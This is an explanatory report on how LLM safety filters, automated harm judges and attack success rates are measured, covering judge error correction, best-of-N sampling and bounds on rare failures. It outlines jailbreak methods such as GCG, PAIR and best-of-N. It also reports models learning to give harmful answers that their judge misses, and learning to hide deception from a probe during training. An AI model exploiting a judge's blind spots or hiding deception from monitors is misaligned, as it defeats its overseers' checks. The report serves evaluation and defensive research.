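On a test set that is half harmful, 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. In deployment, catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

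When harm is rare, human reviewers may also never see harmful exchanges that the filter has flagged. If they have time to read 500 of those 10,095 flagged exchanges, chosen at random, they will see about five of the 95 harmful ones. The developer can raise the threshold to produce fewer flags, but the filter then misses more harm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one in a thousand flags from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe would be correct if one response in 100,000 were deceptive.

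These calculations treat each exchange separately. Someone seriously trying to misuse a model will probably make many attempts, so several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to one blocked answer than when it leads to a closed account.

### What Anthropic's classifiers catch and cost

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests of an improved version, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The filters raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

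The average rate of wrongful refusals across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few users. Anthropic designed these filters to block information about chemical weapons, so chemists are probably wrongly refused more often than most people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its filter needs. A linear probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it requires almost no extra compute. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the filter then combined the two scores. During this trial, the filter only recorded what it would have refused.

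The table compares four systems. Here, "serious weakness" means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
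| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then classifier and probe together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The last system uses far less computation, and this reduction is easy to measure. The gain in safety is less certain because the system's rate of weaknesses is estimated from just one, found in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. At the older filters' rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack on the last system got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

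Anthropic also compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. The older design's rate of 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline, and relative to that, refusals fell by about a third.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of exchanges refuses 500 per million. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 10 of those 500 refusals would be correct. The filter could still be worth having, because it blocks answers automatically and most users would never be refused. But the refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful responses get through. If the filter caught 95% of them, someone would have to read about two million exchanges to find one it had missed.

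A harmful response can still reach the user after a classifier flags it. During red-teaming of an earlier prototype, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have defeated the classifier, but it had worked correctly and the fault was in the surrounding system.

### When a judge's errors become training rewards

Developers also use judges to reward models during training, so a model can learn to give harmful answers that its judge misses. A mistake that the judge makes every time is much more dangerous in training than one it makes occasionally. In Yuan and colleagues' scheme, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, and in the example given earlier, an apology with a safe alternative earned 0.6. Suppose a fully helpful but harmful answer earns 1 when the judge misses the harm and 0 when it doesn't. If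 the judge misses 36% of harmful stories, as HarmBench's classifier did, a harmful story earns 0.36 on average, and training still favours the safe alternative. If the judge misses every harmful answer with harmless text around it, as WildGuard did, those answers earn 1, and training favours them as soon as the model happens to produce some, even if it has no intention to deceive.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that many automated attacks raise their success rates by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of getting the model to produce harmful content. Some use the judge's score to choose their next step, while others generate thousands of responses, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake (see "What does an attack success rate measure, and what does zero mean?"). The paper's human labels are discussed under "How often are automated judges wrong, and can the errors be corrected?".

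Probes can catch fakes that output-based judges miss, but a model rewarded for passing a probe may also learn to fool it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained models against a deception detector on coding tasks where cheating arises naturally, and found that models could learn to hide their deception from the detector.

A developer can reduce this risk by reserving at least one judge for tests and never training against it. This judge helps most if it makes different mistakes from the one that gives the rewards. On Anthropic's red-team data, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so a second judge of a different kind is likely to catch more of what the first one misses.

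## How often are automated judges wrong, and can the errors be corrected?

A developer who wants a second judge with different weaknesses needs to know how often each judge is wrong, and measuring that requires people to read the same responses. One large audit reported that safety judges do little better than chance on responses to jailbreaks. In other tests, similar judges agreed with people about 90% of the time. Much of the difference comes from which responses people read, and that choice also limits how accurately anyone can correct a reported attack success rate.

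### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. It used 100 harmful requests chosen at random from the 400 in HarmBench.

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged and samples many replies.
- GCG adds a string of characters that a program has optimised to make an agreeable reply more likely.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but steers it with a judge's scores.
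- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after seeing how the first one replied.
- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the request and keeps the reply that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.

People rated the replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired outside workers to label another 4,272. The workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

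They then compared the labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 replies, and for every pairing of model and attack, people had labelled half of the replies harmful. A judge that guesses at random or calls every reply harmful would therefore be 50% accurate.

Many of the results were close to 50%. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. No single attack was the hardest to judge for every model, so a judge's accuracy on one combination of attack and model did not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

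A judge can also do badly because its threshold for calling a reply harmful is too high or too low. To rule this out, the researchers measured each judge's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge scored between 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE and 0.64 for GCG, which is too low for any threshold to make its verdicts reliable.

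### Which replies people labelled

The researchers first scored every reply with another judge, a separately trained version of StrongREJECT. They gave people only the replies that scored above 0.5 to label, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to replies that one judge had already rated as harmful.

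A judge can have high overall accuracy even when many of the successes it reports are false. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that every judge recognises. One judge flags the other 1,000 as harmful, and half of those really are. If a second judge can only guess on the flagged replies, it gets about 500 of them right, so its accuracy is about 50% on those replies and 95% on the whole set. It also reports about 500 successes, and about half of them are false.

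The audit included only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had scored 0.5 or higher, so it also can't measure how often that judge misses harm. It can measure how often the other four judges miss harm only among those replies.

The raters scored willingness to comply, so a judge that looks for usable help would be counted as missing harmful replies when their instructions wouldn't work. This can explain some of the apparent misses, but not the false positives, because the raters' test counts more replies as harmful and they still rated many of the flagged replies harmless.

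It is unclear how many of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were false positives, because the paper's figures conflict. It gives the total as both 6,642 and 6,442, though the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It also reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are more likely to be right than the percentages, because the paper also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer. If so, nearly four in five of the flagged replies were false positives. The paper calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither the counts nor the percentages.

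### Tests that chose replies differently

Developers usually report that their safety judges agree closely with people when first validated, and some independent tests still find close agreement. Mu found that HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of a set that included output from GCG and PAIR, two of the attacks in the audit. StrongREJECT's scoring guide reached its 93.0% agreement on the second set, which contained no refusals, so judges don't necessarily fall to chance when the easy cases are removed. But only 73 of those 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 78%.

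*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a harder set of 240 replies, weighted towards cases on which automated judges disagreed. Two people labelled each reply and resolved their disagreements. On the 132 replies they could clearly call safe or harmful, GPT-4o matched their label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times. Leaving out the unclear replies probably raised both judges' scores.

| Source | Replies that people labelled | Judge | Agreement with people |
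|---|---|---|---|
| Mu, first set | Refusals and answers | HarmBench's classifier | 88.3% |
| Mu, second set | No refusals | StrongREJECT's scoring guide | 93.0% |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Many judge disagreements, unclear cases removed | GPT-4o | 78% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by one judge | Average of four judges | 53% or 57% (the paper gives both) |

The studies also differ in their models, attacks and definitions of harm, so selection may not explain the whole range. Still, the audit's headline claim is too broad, because its evidence shows only that these four judges are poor at checking another judge's positive verdicts, at least for the models and attacks tested. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a later test of judges on Chinese questions and answers, repeats the broader claim, citing the audit as showing that judges degrade substantially.

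### Good agreement with almost no harm detected

The audit found judges that flag too much, but a judge can also flag almost nothing and still agree with a reference judge on most replies. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B. It labelled none of the 900 as compliance, whereas the reference judge labelled 128 that way.

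Most of the replies were refusals, and Llama got enough of those right to look reliable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good responses from bad ones because it ignores agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Llama, chance alone would produce about 60% agreement, so κ = (0.78 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.45. κ doesn't show that the judge never labelled a response as compliant, but a simple count of the judge's labels does.

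Llama labelled 96 of the 128 compliant replies as evasive. Bin Safi suggests that small models respond to a reply's form rather than its content. The instructions described evasive replies as ones that retreat into fiction or general overviews, and several of the attacks ask for harmful details in those forms. Two other small models made the same mistake. Without these three models, the highest compliance rate from the remaining judges was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of replies.

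The reference judge probably undercounted compliance as well. People who labelled samples from two of the sets found compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference judge's rates on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%. The samples were small, but the judge's rate was lower in both.

Newer judges built for safety work also disagree with one another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models tested. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that WildGuard tends towards false positives, labelling many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. No single adjustment for strictness or leniency would therefore correct every judge.

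### How errors change a reported rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let *a* be the true share of responses that are harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The expected reported rate, *R*, is

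*R* = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The first term is for real successes that the judge detects, and the second is for its false alarms. Suppose two systems are equally safe, with *a* = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful responses | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
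| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

Suppose two systems each give 100 responses, 50 of them harmful. For system A, the judge flags 38 of the harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones, 46 in total. For system B, it flags 45 harmful and 15 harmless responses, 60 in total. A reader would conclude that A is safer by 14 percentage points, although the systems are equally harmful and only the judge's error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which earlier researchers' judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models.

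False alarms matter most when a model is nearly safe. If only 1% of system A's responses were harmful, the judge would still report 0.76 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99, or about 17%. As the true rate rises, missed harm matters more, and eventually the reported rate becomes too low. The two errors cancel when

*a* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

This is 40% for system A and 75% for system B. The true rate of 50% is above the first figure and below the second, so the same judge understates harm in A and overstates it in B.

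### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*a* = (*R* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language-model judges. A tester estimates the two error rates by having people label some of the responses.

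Those estimates are uncertain, and the correction magnifies the uncertainty. If people label *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless responses, and the judge marks *n* responses in the main test, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*R*(1 − *R*)/*n* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 100 labels of each kind and a very large main test, system B's corrected rate would have a 95% margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. For a judge near chance, with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the same number of labels gives a margin of about ±69 points, which covers every possible rate. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about harm, and the formula divides by zero.

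The correction also fails when the judge's error rates were measured on responses unlike the ones being judged. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of harmful responses changes, provided that the judge's error rates don't. The Coin Flip results suggest that these rates change with the model and the attack. Suppose a tester pools the labels for systems A and B and uses the average error rates for both, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 38% and 62%, so the correction has widened the false gap from 14 points to 23.

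Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared error rates reversed a result. Judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology exam questions. For one judge, Mistral Large, TPR minus FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the weaker model was better. The questions tested knowledge rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies. Fiedler recommends checking TPR minus FPR separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. An alternative, PPI++, starts from human labels for the model under test and uses the judge mainly to reduce the uncertainty. It works better with weak judges, but it generally needs new labels for every model.

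### An impossible corrected rate

A benchmark released in October 2026 shows how poorly a judge's error rates can carry over from one setting to another. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks on eight open models for MLCommons, an industry consortium. Their judge, a group of language models working in stages, classified 11.08% of responses to plain requests as harmful, and 18.65% of responses under attack. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless ones.

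These figures can't all describe the same responses. With an FPR of 37.9%, the judge would be expected to flag at least that share of responses even from a perfectly safe model. Putting the result for attacks into the formula gives

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42

A harmful-answer rate of −42% is impossible, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark must have differed from those on the labelled set. One likely reason is that the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The labelled set had 859 responses to attacks on just 15 requests, and none from two attacks that the team added later.

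Maple and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. They rely more on grades, which divide each model's rate by that of a reference model, and expect this to offset part of the judge's error, but division can't remove false alarms. At the error rates they measured, two models with true rates of 10% and 20% would have reported rates of about 42% and 47%, a ratio of only 1.1 instead of 2. Subtracting one reported rate from the other does remove the false alarms if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, but it understates the true difference, which here would appear as 4.6 points instead of 10.

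### False positives in best-of-N attacks

The Coin Flip researchers used a simpler correction because they had no labels for the replies that StrongREJECT passed as safe. They multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. For single responses, this gives

*R* × precision = TPR × *a*

The corrected rate excludes false alarms, but it also excludes any harm the judge missed, so the true rate may be higher. In one comparison of attacks, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

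Best-of-N is especially exposed because it counts as a success if any one of its many replies gets a positive verdict. Suppose all the replies are harmless, the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of them, and its mistakes are independent. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, selecting from many replies amplifies false positives. The chance of at least one in *K* replies is

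1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and checks 10,000 replies to each request, it would report a success for 63% of requests even to a model that never complied.

The audit's proposed remedy is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful, as the audit's counts imply, five independent flags would give a 70% chance that at least one reply is harmful, and ten would give 91%. The gain may be smaller in practice because replies to the same request are often similar, so a judge can make the same mistake on several of them. A person can read all ten to check whether any is harmful, which takes far less time than reading thousands of replies.

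### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Using several judges might seem to solve the problem without people. To test this, the Coin Flip researchers calculated a concordance score from *p*, the share of judges that call a reply harmful:

score = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The agreement score is 1 when all four judges agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the average agreement score was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong. The averages of the judges' own numerical scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

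The judges tended to fail on the same replies. Three of the four judged 51% to 59% of all replies correctly, but only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the errors were independent, the two rates would have been about the same.

Part of this is probably due to how the replies were selected. StrongREJECT had already flagged every one as harmful, and a harmless reply that one judge wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by others. A panel may do better on ordinary replies. However, MLCommons also used a group of models, chosen as the best of several candidates, and it still wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless responses in its labelled set. Disagreement within a panel is more useful than agreement, because it shows people which replies to read first.

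### Easier requests, harder tests and more human labels

Coin Flip also provides two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Results on it should be less noisy, but the judges are still wrong 30% of the time. The researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to calculate the 70%, so some of the gain may not hold on new replies. Dropping requests that are hard to judge also changes what the benchmark measures. For example, a model could get worse at refusing to write subtle propaganda, and a benchmark limited to easily judged harms might not show it.

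JudgeStressTest contains the 971 replies, from a pool balanced between harmful and harmless ones, that at most one of four judges classified correctly. A developer can use it to find weaknesses in a new judge, but not to estimate how often that judge will be wrong in use, because it overrepresents replies that older judges got wrong. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, creates new tests by editing responses. Some edits keep the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same, while others change the meaning enough that the verdict should change too. In early trials with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout, and changes in formatting or length were enough to cause errors.

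Neither dataset provides the error rates that the correction needs. To measure them, people have to label replies from each combination of model and attack, including replies that the judge passed as safe. The audit had 20 such combinations, so 200 labels for each would total 4,000, fewer than the researchers collected. But if 1% of the replies that a judge passes are harmful, a person who reads 200 of them will find about two, too few for a useful estimate of the TPR. Reading more of the replies on which other judges disagree would help, as long as the tester also samples the rest and weights the results to match the full set.

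Human labellers also need a clear definition of harm. Nine reviewers for MLCommons labelled the same 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a response made the harmful act seem acceptable and 0.63 on whether it helped someone carry it out. A single reviewer labelled the other 819. In Bin Safi's study, later decisions about borderline cases raised the share of replies that one judge counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share it counted as compliance stayed at about 22%. The replies hadn't changed, so a correction based on the earlier labels would have been wrong for the later rates.

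## What does an attack success rate measure, and what does zero mean?

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge scores every response correctly. One may be based on a single response to each request, and the other on the worst of several hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore argue that readers should ask what quantity each rate estimates before comparing them.

### Rates as estimates

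They compare red-teaming to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% of those on the standard one are alive after three years. These figures describe the people in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate how future patients will do. If the 65% were instead measured after two years, the figures wouldn't show that the new drug was better, however many patients took part.

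An attack success rate also estimates the probability that an attack achieves a goal drawn from some wider set. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing these rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure the probability it estimates. They use a threat model with three parts to specify exactly what a rate estimates.

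- The success criterion defines which responses count as failures of the system. A judge only approximates it.
- The goal distribution says which harmful requests matter and how often each kind comes up. The prompts in a test are meant to be a sample from it.
- The conditions of attack cover the attacker's methods, resources and access to the model.

Researchers also need a rule for turning several attempts at a goal into one result. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attacker makes ten, the first rule gives a rate of 99.9% and the second 0.1%.

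Comparing a model's attack success rates for two kinds of harm can be misleading too. If the fraud requests in a test are cruder than the hate speech requests, the model may refuse more of them without being any safer against fraud. Some tests also include requests that are harmless to answer (see "Do safety tests resemble real misuse?").

### One response or the best of 392

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on Llama-2 13B Chat of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG.

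Generation Exploitation changes the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token. The best known setting is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely. Huang and colleagues used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses with each, making 392 responses per request. A scoring model selected the response it rated most harmful, and the judge marked that one. GCG ran 500 optimisation steps for each request, but the judge marked only one response, which was to the final version of the prompt.

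Suppose each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98

The same request would therefore count as a success about 98% of the time under one attack's rule and 1% of the time under the other's. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two rates. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the intermediate strings from its search.

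Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. For the 13B model, the attack success rate for single responses stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

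Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The single-response success rate is 20%, and after 49 attempts at each request, still only 20% have succeeded. If all 100 requests instead have a 20% chance on each attempt, the single-response rate is again 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second case by giving a small chance of success to requests that had almost none. So an average rate is not enough to predict what repeated attempts will achieve. To address this, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models how the chance of success varies between requests.

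### Asking the same question again

If extra attempts alone raise the success rate, a sophisticated attack should have to beat simply repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline used only one response to each plain request.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on Llama-2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, sampling up to 50 responses to each of the 160 plain requests at a temperature of 2.0. The success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% (±4 points), and most of the others were below 60%. Much of the apparent advantage of elaborate attacks may therefore come from the number of attempts. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many responses show that it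 beats resampling the plain request.

The 83% is less reliable as an estimate of how often the model gave real help. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were harmless. A temperature of 2.0 is also high enough to make text incoherent, and with 50 responses per request, a request counts as a success even if only one response is wrongly judged harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, matching refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model with StrongREJECT's scoring guide 50%. One researcher's informal reading put the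 rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore probably uncovered real failures, but on perhaps half of the requests.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that presents the request as science fiction succeeded 32% of the time with one response, while an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Neither ranking is correct for every attacker, because some can make more attempts than others.

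### The rule of three

Often a test finds no failures at all. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a bad reaction, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive what such a result can rule out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

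(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. The test result makes higher rates implausible, but the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

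*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. The table shows how many tests without a failure are needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that a model with that failure rate would pass all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed | Chance of passing all 520 |
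|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur argues that benchmarks are still useful, since a few hundred requests are enough to rule out common failures. But a popular model may receive millions of requests a day, so even a failure rate that 520 tests would almost certainly miss could produce many failures daily.

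What a zero means also depends on how well the testers could detect harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before trusting a report of no side effects. If a judge catches only half of all harmful responses, finding none in 1,000 tests gives an upper bound on the true attack success rate of about 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

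Published results of zero often lack the details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's from a set of tasks with 30 attempts at each. Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. None of these numbers can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A reported "0%" may also not mean zero failures, because four failures in 1,000 round to 0%.

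### What counts as one test

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark authors often write many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur suggests a standard correction for this:

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of requests in each group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For 1,000 requests in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of requests is 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to about 1%, although this is an approximation.

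Sending the same request many times also gives less information than sending many different ones. A thousand clean responses to one request show that the model is unlikely to fail on that request, but they give almost no information about others. A few responses per request, however, give little information about any single one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took three responses from each model to each prompt, and in 81.7% of cases none was a failure. By the exact formula, three clean responses leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for that model and prompt.

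Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a harmful response to four of the prompts. A reader can work out that the model is likely to give at least one harmful response in five to between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts. But the reader can't work out how often a single response is harmful, because the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640. The rate per response matters because users receive responses one at a time.

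### Requests unlike the test, and attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every one in Welsh. A developer who tests it on 1,000 English requests will find no failures and report a bound of 0.3%. If a tenth of the harmful requests from real users are in Welsh, the true failure rate is 10%. Testing another million English requests would bring the bound close to zero, but the failure rate for these users would still be 10%.

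When an attacker adapts, each message depends on the response to the one before, so Kaur counts a campaign of 100 such messages as one test. A second test would need another tester, or the same method restarted from scratch. If one campaign fails (*n* = 1), the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that the next one succeeds. After five independent campaigns fail, the bound is still 45%.

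A failed campaign can still be good evidence of safety if the testers are skilled. Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. It fails against 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is safe. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of requests and safe ones on 0.05%. But if the team can also break 85% of the safe models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. A developer can estimate how often the team breaks unsafe models by having it attack a model known to be unsafe, but few developers publish the result. Even a very capable team can't represent attackers who use methods not yet invented.

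### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. Their method starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A model may refuse two requests in a test even though one has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has almost none.

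A larger set of requests will usually contain some with higher elicitation probabilities. The researchers found that each time the number of requests increases tenfold, the highest probability, *p*, tends to rise so that −ln *p* shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and finds that the top 1% have a probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% a probability of at least 0.1%. The values of −ln *p* are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

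| Number of requests | −ln *p* | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | about 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | about 2% |

Jones and colleagues gave each request a score of −ln(−ln *p*), then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The fit relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

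They had a model write large numbers of requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used part of each set to forecast the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

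Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular harmful answer, which can be calculated without sampling. This differs from the probability of getting any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew at least 100 responses to each request and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

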